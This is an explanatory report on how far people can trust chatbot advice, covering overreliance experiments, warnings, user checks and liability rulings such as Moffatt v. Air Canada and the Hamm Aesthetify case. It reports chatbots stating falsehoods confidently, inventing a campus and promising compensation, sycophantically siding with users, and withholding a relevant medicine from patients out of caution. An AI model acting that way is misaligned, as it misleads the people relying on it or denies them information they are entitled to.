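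A fourth experiment, with 386 adults, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The first time an adviser disagreed with a participant, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 83 percent of the time and the human advisers 50 percent. This suggests that many people trust a chatbot before it has any record with them. It doesn't show that they would trust a chatbot over a doctor, because the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. With a perfect record, GPT-5's success rate rose only to 90 percent. That increase could have been due to chance, although a comparison that better accounted for whether GPT-5's answers were true found a larger one. The farmer, who was sceptical at first, may be less typical than people who trust a chatbot from the start.

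Outside a laboratory, nobody tells users the correct answer after each conversation. They may discover a tax mistake late, and may never discover that they could have claimed compensation for a flight. Most minor illnesses clear up by themselves, so bad advice about a rash often seems to have worked.

### The novice's problem

People ask for advice because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of what they get. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments to estimate how much less persuasive the AI was when it argued for a false answer instead of a true one. The gap was only about 1 percentage point among people 50 percent confident in their own view, and 17 points among those 90 percent confident. Nearly all of this protection went to people who were both confident and right, but 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were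 wrong.

Knowing a little about a topic may not help users catch errors much. In the experiment on checking, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. The students who rated themselves as more expert got more questions right on their own, but they were no better at resisting the assistant's wrong answers. Only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", though, so few of these students were real experts. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better.

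Irish business owner Kathryn Boyd and the pesticide dealer in Anhui each knew the specific fact that exposed the error, but people who know such a fact seldom need to ask a chatbot.

### The cost of checking

A user who can't judge an answer can still check it, but that takes time. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, which the user values at £3, and 2 percent of answers are wrong. Even if the check always found the error, it would be worth doing only when a mistake would cost more than £150 (£3 ÷ 0.02). Skipping the check is therefore sensible for most everyday questions, but not when the stakes are high. A 2 percent chance of losing a crop worth 150,000 yuan is an expected loss of 3,000 yuan, far more than the cost of phoning an agronomist.

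People don't seem to decide case by case whether to check, however. Of the 199 people that Yazan and colleagues tracked, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sites, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The experiment gave people little reason to vary their behaviour, because every question was worth the same ten pence. A test in which some mistakes had much worse consequences than others would be needed to show whether people check more when it matters.

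Users who check an answer can still miss the error. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which web pages tend to mislead or contradict each other. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they may also have differed from the other participants in ways that affected their accuracy.

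Under time pressure, people often fail to check a chatbot's answers or check them badly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people used the replies to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The time limits were tight enough that people needed the chatbot's help to finish. Those who let more errors through tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole sections of the replies. Some doubted a reply and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the error. Those who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted.

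Taking longer isn't enough by itself to catch an error. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which people judged whether claims were true, found almost no correlation between how long they took and how accurate they were. When they had help from a model or from retrieved documents, their confidence in wrong judgements still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

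### Rejecting good advice

Some users make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 22 percent of people kept their own wrong answer when GPT-5 argued for the correct one. One person whom Yazan and colleagues tracked wrote, "I don't think AI or chatbots are trustworthy". In that study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, which helped them when it was wrong but hurt them when it was right. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have decided that the chatbot was wrong before they judged the question too hard for it.

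Overruling a model doesn't necessarily improve the answer. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions after reading a model's reply. Participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

Professionals may be biased against AI as well. Shekar and colleagues asked six physicians to rate replies from GPT-3 and from doctors without knowing who wrote each one, and both sets got similar marks. Three other physicians, who knew the source, rated GPT-3's replies significantly lower. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not explain the whole gap.

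Rejecting good advice can be as dangerous as accepting bad advice. A patient who ignores a chatbot's correct warning to go to hospital loses the same hours as one whom a chatbot falsely reassures. Telling everyone to trust chatbots less would therefore do some harm. In the earlier example, 850 of 1,000 confidently worded answers are right. If people rely on 65 percent of the answers, they accept about 98 wrong ones and pass over about 298 right ones. If they rely on only 40 percent of both right and wrong answers, they accept 60 wrong ones and pass over 510 right ones. They avoid about 38 errors but miss about 212 more good answers, which is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer is more than about 5.7 times as bad as passing over a right one. That is likely if people who pass over an answer check a pesticide label instead, but much less likely if they stay at home with chest pain.

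## Which warnings and checks stop a wrong answer from being acted on

An ideal warning would make people doubt a chatbot's wrong answers but not its right ones. How well a real warning does this depends on where it appears and how much work it leaves to the user.

| Warning | Example | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The service is not for diagnosis or treatment | Find the document, read it, and remember it when a question comes up |
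| Fixed banner | "AI can make mistakes" | Notice it, guess whether this answer is one of the mistakes, and work out how to check |
| General caution in the answer | "I am not a doctor" | The same, though the reminder arrives with the answer |
| Specific warning | "This product kills some crops, so look for yours on the label" | Carry out one named check |
| Referral | "See your GP this week" | Reach a professional, which takes time and often money |
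| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Find another source |

In the sesame case, Wu overlooked a fixed banner that read, in Strip-Till Farmer's translation, "AI generation may be incorrect, please verify". Even if he had noticed it, he would still have had to work out which of four chemicals to check and where to check it.

### What models put in their answers

Most new models rarely include a statement that they aren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models from five companies, three times each. They searched the replies for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

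| Year of the model's release | Replies with such a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The mix of companies changes from year to year, which may explain part of the fall in disclaimers. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 16.5 percent of replies for GPT-4 to none for GPT-4.5.

These figures cover only the general caution. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, and they used the models through a programming interface, where an app's fixed banner wouldn't appear. Referrals to a doctor are far more common. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) reports a July 2025 test in which four models each answered 227 questions from real patients. Of the 908 replies, 97 percent recommended a medical professional.

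In the newest measurement, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models about mental health. When the question came from a patient or a relative, 95 percent of replies recommended a professional and 14 percent included a statement that the model wasn't qualified. A language model did the counting, and it found referrals somewhat more often than human coders did. Twenty-one models included the statement in fewer than 2 percent of their replies, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91 percent. Flathers and colleagues found no clear trend from older to newer models, so the steep decline up to 2025 doesn't hold for every company.

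Losing the general caution matters less than the falling percentages suggest, because a patient who has just read "see a doctor this week" gains little from also reading that the chatbot isn't a doctor. Referrals that lack urgency are a more serious weakness, and a high referral rate can hide them. The raters judged 40 of the 227 patients' questions to be highly urgent. By Reis's published counts, GPT-4o gave an urgent referral for at most 21 of them, and nearly all the rest of the 40 got a recommendation to see a doctor with no indication of hurry. These tests also used single messages, so they would miss the way cautions became less frequent over the long conversations with Winters and Wan.

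### Less trust or better judgement

A warning can prevent errors by making people follow less advice of every kind, or by helping them tell good advice from bad. Only experiments that include both good and bad advice can show which is happening. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, gave 400 people difficult logic questions from a law school admission test. Each person answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time, and answered again. Some people saw a disclaimer under the advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information", some saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red, and some saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the advice.

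| Added to the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer made people more independent, but also seem to have discouraged them from taking good advice. This second effect could be chance, but it would matter a great deal in practice because most advice is right. If 85 of every 100 suggestions were good, highlighting at these rates would prevent about three mistakes but lose the user about 12 correct answers.

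Only the disclaimer clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. It produced no clear improvement when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The conditions also favoured the disclaimer, because participants had already thought about each question, earned a bonus for correct answers, and took part for only about ten minutes, which is too short for anyone to get used to a warning.

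Other experiments show that people can trust a chatbot less and still be influenced by it just as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot had been instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. A plainer banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect.

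The plain banner may have failed because people already knew what was in it. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 percent of the people who saw no label knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence, so a warning may work better when it contains something people don't know. The sycophancy banner also contained new information and still failed, but someone who doubts a chatbot's view of a quarrel with a friend has no obvious place to check it. A warning about a drug dose might do more, because people can check the dose on a label or leaflet.

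Warnings about AI health advice have had mixed results. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a series of cards explaining the risks of using AI for health information. These participants trusted AI less than those who saw only a generic disclaimer, but felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on it. The study measured people's attitudes, not what they did. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that disclaimers made their 115 participants more likely to say they would seek a second opinion in some medical scenarios but not in others. Reis cites an older experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, and another study suggesting that disclaimers alone have little effect.

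#### Sources, stated doubt and forced pauses

Links to sources have some of the best results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What the reply contained | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
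| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and adding sources to explained answers cut agreement with the wrong ones by only about six points.

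The benefit would probably be larger if more people opened the links, but 189 of the 308 never did. When the chatbot was wrong, 37 percent of people who had clicked on a source answered correctly, compared with 24 percent of those who hadn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in this experiment were also real and relevant, while *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support.

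Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One reply put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, and 83 percent of the time when it didn't. Reading the whole reply for contradictions is therefore an easy and useful check, although most wrong answers will pass it.

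A chatbot can also display how certain it is, but people need to know what to do with that figure, even when it is accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), several people who saw such figures beside medical answers complained that they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. Many participants checked answers that had no figures, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes and could see links and a search tool on the page. Putting tools for checking next to an answer may encourage people to check it as much as expressing doubt does.

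Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the chatbot's. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), measures like this reduce automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three such measures failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective measures are often the ones that frustrate people most. A company that imposed a pause on every question would probably lose users to a rival that didn't, so pauses make most sense for a few dangerous subjects.

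### Why the same warning stops working

People learn to ignore a warning that keeps proving unnecessary, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue. Ignoring it is partly rational. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong. If every answer carries the same warning, seeing it leaves the chance of an error at 2 percent. Now suppose the warning appears on only 10 percent of answers, but on 80 percent of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is then

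0.02 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 0.16,

or 16 percent, while the chance for an answer without one falls to about 0.4 percent. A user has good reason to stop and check when the risk jumps to eight times its usual level.

Many models are bad at recognising their own likely errors. A company can avoid relying on this ability by tying the warning to the danger of the action. Whenever a chatbot recommends a pesticide, it could tell the user to check that the label lists the crop, even if it has no information about fomesafen and sesame. It could also point to the leaflet whenever someone plans to stop a medicine. A farmer who asks every week about spraying would get used to this warning too, but would at least have a quick check to do.

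Models haven't always added warnings to answers that could be dangerous if wrong. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 81 percent of its replies about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

### When caution does harm

More caution can also mean less information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. Flathers and colleagues described the same case to the models in a clinician's words and in a patient's, and asked for a recommendation. The models suggested the drug in 92 percent of replies to the clinician and 18 percent of replies to the patient. When the patient asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79 percent, but many patients wouldn't know to ask. Some caution is reasonable because patients can't prescribe the drug for themselves,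 but someone without a doctor may never learn that it exists.

Advice to see a doctor does little for a person who can't get an appointment or pay for one, and if the reply contains little else, that person may have to guess what to do. It would help them more to know which symptoms justify the expense of an emergency department, and what they can safely do until then. People with easy access to doctors, however, may follow every referral, and Reis warns that cautious advice could lead to overuse of health services.

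Refusal is the most protective warning if the user then gives up the plan or asks a professional. It can backfire if the user asks a stranger on a forum or rewords the question until the chatbot answers. A refusal that explains the danger would at least leave the user better informed.

### Four checks, in order

Users can check an answer themselves without waiting for better warnings. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

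The first thing to check is whether acting on the advice can be undone. If it can, and a mistake would soon show, trying the advice is often the quickest way to test it. Waiting can also do permanent harm. When someone has signs of a stroke, lost hours can't be recovered, and calling an ambulance right away is safer than checking further because an unnecessary ambulance does far less harm than a late one.

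Before taking a step that can't be undone, users should check the document that governs it, such as the product label, drug leaflet, insurance policy or tax authority's page. They should open the document itself rather than rely on the chatbot's summary, and make sure it is for the right product, country and year. Someone with no financial knowledge could have spotted the incorrect £25,000 ISA allowance in the Which? test by comparing it with the figure on the British government's ISA page.

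The next check is to ask a person whose answer comes from a different source. A friend who consults a chatbot before replying adds almost nothing. Describing the problem is better than reading out the chatbot's solution, because a plausible answer can sway the adviser too. A pharmacist, a pesticide dealer or a tax helpline is good enough for many questions. Dealers want to sell their products, but they also have a reason to give sound advice because they want customers to come back.

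A final check is to try the advice on a small scale. This works when any harm appears quickly and a small part behaves like the whole, as when testing a cleaning product on a hidden corner of a carpet. It fails when the harm builds up slowly. The man in Seattle took sodium bromide for three months before he reached hospital, so a few days' trial would probably have reassured him.

#### Asking the same chatbot again

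Many people's first thought is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Kim and colleagues note that models often change an answer when a user challenges it or rewords or repeats the question. A change shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which.

Getting the same answer twice from a chatbot is only limited evidence that the answer is right, because both answers come from the same training and often from the same incomplete question. In the factual test by Kalai and colleagues, one in four of the answers that GPT-5 repeated on a second attempt was wrong, though the proportion would be lower for easier questions.

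Asking again in the same conversation is likely to work less well than asking in a new one, because the model bases its next reply partly on its earlier one. A user who has no other source should start a new conversation, leave out the first answer, and ask where to find the governing document.

### Checking the sesame plan

Wu's plan failed the opening question because herbicide can't be removed from a field once it has been sprayed. His next step would have been to check whether each product's label listed sesame among the crops it could be used on. The local dealer described fomesafen as a soybean herbicide, so its label probably didn't list sesame, which alone would have been reason to stop. Wu could have checked this without knowing how the chemical works or why soybeans survive it, so labels are especially useful to people who can't judge the advice itself.

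If the label was unclear to him, he could have asked the dealer or called the 12316 line. A good question would have been what to spray by drone on weeds in a sesame field, with no mention of the chatbot.

The last check was a test strip. A tenth of a mu, about 67 square metres, held a crop worth roughly 100 yuan by Wu's own valuation. He would have had to spray it from above with the same mixture at the same strength, because a gentler trial could have spared the plants. The whole field withered by the next day, so the strip very probably would have too. A strip that looked healthy after one day would have been less conclusive, because some herbicides take a week or more to show their effect, and it could never have ruled out residue that harms the next crop.

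### When a check is worth its cost

The simple rule that a check pays when it costs less than the chance of an error times the loss assumes that the check always finds the error. Since real checks miss some, a more exact version is

cost of the check < chance of error × share of errors the check catches × loss.

Each check that the plan passes also lowers the chance that an error remains, so the next check is less likely to find one. Suppose 2 percent of spraying plans like Wu's would destroy a crop worth 150,000 yuan. The costs and catch rates below are invented.

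| Check | Chance of error beforehand | Share of errors caught | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | 2% | 80% | 2,400 yuan | 10 yuan |
| Phone an adviser | 0.4% | 75% | 450 yuan | 20 yuan |
| Spray a test strip | 0.1% | 90% | 135 yuan | 200 yuan |

With these numbers, the label and the phone call are easily worth it, but adding a test strip is not. For a farmer who has no label and can't reach an adviser, the strip would save an expected 2,700 yuan. It would also be worth adding to the other two checks if the plan were unusual enough to have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, because the expected saving would rise to about 675 yuan.

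The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate, and a long run of good answers tends to make people underestimate it. The size of the loss is usually much clearer. A user who is unsure of the chance of error can use the rule to work out how low it would have to be before the check was a waste. For a label check that costs ten yuan, with the catch rate above, it would have to be below about one in 12,000.

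## When a business's own chatbot gives the advice: what courts have decided

Liability for money lost through a chatbot's mistake is easier to decide when a business offers the chatbot to its customers, because the user was dealing with that business and usually asking about something it sells. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have both ruled against businesses whose chatbots gave wrong information.

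### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's reply that customers who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by sending a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

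The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which said that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid full price for a ticket in each direction. An Air Canada agent told him by phone that the bereavement fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. He applied for the fare on 17 November, the day before he flew home, and spent the next few months trying to get a refund. When he sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

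That admission made the case unusually simple. Moffatt had only a screenshot of part of the conversation, but nobody disputed what the chatbot had told him.

#### How he proved negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt represented himself and didn't name a legal claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which covers losses from relying on a false statement made without reasonable care. The claimant has to show that each of five elements is more likely true than not.

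| Element | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| A duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was providing a service to a consumer |
| An untrue or misleading statement | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy |
| Carelessness | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't |
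| A resulting loss | He would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would pay full fare |

The finding that Air Canada was careless rests on less evidence than the tribunal's other findings. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision mentions no evidence of testing. Rivers pointed instead to the airline's failure to explain why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot. A company with good records of its testing would have more evidence to use in its defence.

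Users may be legally entitled to rely on a chatbot's advice even when it would be prudent to check it. Moffatt could have caught the mistake by following the link, but Rivers held that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another.

#### The chatbot as a separate party

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect meant the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline may not have put it that way. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

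Air Canada's defence would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because a business is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers at work. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News said the tribunal clearly thought the airline was better placed than a customer to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers held that it had not proved this defence. In a message to fellow law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. In reply, Kelvin Low asked what the missing terms were and whether they would hold up against a consumer. Another airline could still try this defence, presumably by submitting its contract as evidence.

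#### The award

Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference between what he had paid and what he would have paid at the bereavement fare, which Rivers calculated as $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88 on its own figures.

It is also unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used a language model. Moffatt's conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots picked from prewritten answers. Barry Sookman (2024), in a commentary also called *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and the step was even smaller if this chatbot was such a tool.

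### The Hamm decision

The German case certainly involved AI. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. The company's managing directors are two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. When asked about their titles in two other ways, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments".

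Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association that has published the judgment, demanded that Aesthetify sign a promise not to repeat the statements, with a penalty for breaking it. The company switched the chatbot off, then had it reprogrammed to answer neutrally and to filter out the German word for a specialist doctor. Aesthetify admitted the error but would not sign, so the association sued.

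The association relied on section 5 of Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct that is likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise make. It therefore didn't have to find a patient who had booked a treatment because of the false titles. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered the company to pay the association €260 for its warning letter, plus interest. The defendant was the two doctors' company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as the ones held responsible.

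#### The defences the court rejected

Aesthetify mainly argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, choosing its words by statistical probability, so its answers were not the company's conduct. The court replied that the company had put the chatbot into operation and could control what it told customers, as the quick repair proved. It compared the chatbot to an online program that assembles contracts from a user's answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated that program's output as its operator's own conduct, even though no human approved each document. The judges in Aesthetify's case acknowledged that the contract program used text written by people and that the chatbot might not have, but they didn't think this changed the result.

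The company also argued that it couldn't have foreseen the error, saying that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own accurate material. The court said foreseeability would matter if a third party had broken the law, as when a seller misleads buyers on someone else's online marketplace, but that a company's chatbot is not a third party.

The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost on foreseeability anyway, because people considering cosmetic surgery can be expected to ask whether the doctor is a specialist. In their view, the company should have prepared the chatbot for that question before launching it. This reasoning would be harder to apply to an unusual question that a careful business would not think to test.

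Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and will check the answers. The court found no basis for this and said that many people trust computers more than humans because computers seem less prone to error. The court cited no research for this claim, but the experiments on overreliance give it some support.

The judges didn't decide whether a business would be responsible for a false answer that a user provoked with a leading question. They didn't consider the questions in this case leading, although one question named the title that the chatbot then confirmed. Because models tend to agree with users, later defendants are likely to argue that a leading question provoked the false answer.

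#### The appeal

The ruling is not yet settled law. As Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains, a special statute sends this kind of consumer case straight to a higher regional court, so Hamm was the first court to hear it. The judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June. In late November, the German trade article *KI-Chatbots* (2026) still cited the Hamm court as the authority on the subject.

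### California's AB 316

Air Canada and Aesthetify both tried to distance themselves from their chatbots. A California statute, AB 316, has restricted such arguments since 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers model makers as well as deployers. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

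The Assembly approved the final version of the bill by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Its sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was concerned about more than bad advice. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), published by her office, she cites cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't create a new right to sue. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as Krell introduced it, only banned that defence. The final law also preserves a defendant's right to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

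Suppose a California garden shop's chatbot recommends a weedkiller, and a customer who follows the advice loses a $20,000 crop. The shop can't argue that the chatbot acted on its own, but it can still make several other arguments.

| Argument | Allowed under AB 316? |
|---|---|
| "The AI did this by itself, so we are not responsible" | No |
| "Frost killed the crop before the weedkiller could" | Yes, as causation |
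| "No reasonable shop could have expected this answer" | Yes, as foreseeability |
| "The grower ignored the label" | Yes, as shared fault |
| "The company that supplied the model was careless" | Yes, as shared fault |

If a jury assigned 20 percent of the fault to the grower for ignoring the label, the award would normally fall to $16,000.

A company barred from arguing that its chatbot is autonomous can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would write. This could revive much of the barred argument, and it sounds plausible because language models are unpredictable. The best response is probably the Hamm court's, that a business can foresee the obvious questions and that a chatbot will sometimes invent answers, even if it can't predict the exact words. American courts have yet to decide how widely that reasoning applies, and in June 2026 DLA Piper knew of no decided US case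 like the Canadian and German ones.

### What the rulings have in common

In both cases, an identifiable business put the chatbot on its own website, the people asking were customers or likely customers, and the false statement was about the business's own services. Each of these facts made the ruling easier. Air Canada knew its refund policy and Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications, so both could have checked the chatbot's answer against information they already had. Customers also had good reason to think the businesses knew these things.

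Other questions fit the pattern less well.

| Who answers, and about what | Identifiable business | Customer relationship | Its own services |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot, about refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pesticide dealer's chatbot, about what to spray on sesame | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| An airline's chatbot, about flying soon after an operation | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| A city's chatbot, about a resident's housing benefit | A public body | Not in the commercial sense | Yes |
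| A general assistant, about any of these | The model maker | Yes, but not with the airline, dealer or city | No |

In the last row, Air Canada would have a good argument that it never made the statement. The user would have to bring a claim against the model maker, which raises different questions.

A Chinese ruling shows that a company doesn't have to honour everything its chatbot writes. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus, Sixth Tone reports. When he proved the mistake, it promised him compensation and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. According to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, the court held that the promise did not bind the company because an AI is not a legal subject and can't act as a company's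 agent.

Rivers also treated the chatbot as having no legal identity, yet he reached the opposite result. One reason is that the claims were different. A binding promise requires someone who intends to be bound, while a company can be liable for a misleading statement it never intended to make. The AI in Hangzhou was also answering a question about another organization's campus.

### Banking, insurance, health and public services

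No reported ruling appears to require a bank, insurer or public body to compensate someone for its chatbot's wrong advice. The nearest British example is a complaint about Santander, in the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5841033*. A customer who needed his full credit card number tried the bank's chatbot without success, then gave up on its automated phone line after about three and a half minutes. He complained about poor service, not false information, but the case shows that the ombudsman will consider a complaint about a bank's chatbot.

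Lawyers and trade publications have quickly applied the Hamm decision to other situations. *KI-Chatbots* presents it as a warning to insurance brokers. ZWP online's *Wer steht ein für das, was die KI sagt oder empfiehlt?*, written for medical readers, extends the question of liability to what a practice's AI recommends, including in diagnosis and treatment planning. This is plausible, particularly because the Hamm judges expected special care from health businesses. But they ruled on false job titles, and a patient harmed by a chatbot's medical advice would need to bring a different claim and prove that the advice caused the injury.

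Claims against public services may need a different legal basis. Rivers derived Air Canada's duty of care from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. A resident who asks a city's chatbot about a benefit isn't buying anything, so a court would have to base the duty on something else.

Courts are also holding companies responsible for AI statements that damage someone's reputation. A Munich court attributed false claims in Google's AI summaries to Google, according to Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* (2026). Oxford Law Blogs groups this ruling with others from Hamm, Hamburg and Frankfurt and describes German courts as converging on the same principle. In a defamation case, however, the victim is the person the statement is about. A user who acts on bad advice also has to show that relying on it was reasonable and led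 to the loss.

### Larger losses and injuries

DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for what their chatbots tell customers. The two decisions don't go that far. Rivers required carelessness, though he inferred it from very little, and the Hamm court issued an order to stop rather than awarding damages for a loss.

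The small sums also make the rulings a weaker guide for a person with a serious loss. Air Canada sent an employee instead of a lawyer and didn't submit its own contract. With a million dollars at stake, it would probably have hired experts to describe the chatbot's testing and contested every element of the claim. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court and its decisions don't bind courts. Neither business relied on a warning beside the chat window, so the rulings don't settle whether a prominent "AI can make mistakes" notice would have helped.

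An injured customer might find it easier than Moffatt did to establish a duty of care, because common-law courts have traditionally been more willing to recognise a duty to avoid injuring people than a duty to protect them from purely financial loss. Causation would usually be harder to show. Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares, which he could prove with his tickets and a phone quote. If a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly told a customer that two medicines were safe together and she later collapsed, she would need medical evidence that the combination was responsible, and the pharmacy could ask whether she had read the leaflet.

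## When a general assistant gives the advice: claims against its maker and the defences

Someone harmed by a general assistant's advice usually has only the model maker to sue. Moffatt could show that Air Canada's chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy, but a user who asks about dizzy spells has no comparable OpenAI policy to point to. American lawyers are therefore trying several legal theories at once. Scott Winters's complaint contains eight claims against OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sam Nelson's parents make many of the same claims in Turner-Scott v. OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law, they allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, as well as violations of California's unfair-competition law and a statute on AI and medical licences.

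### What the plaintiffs have to prove

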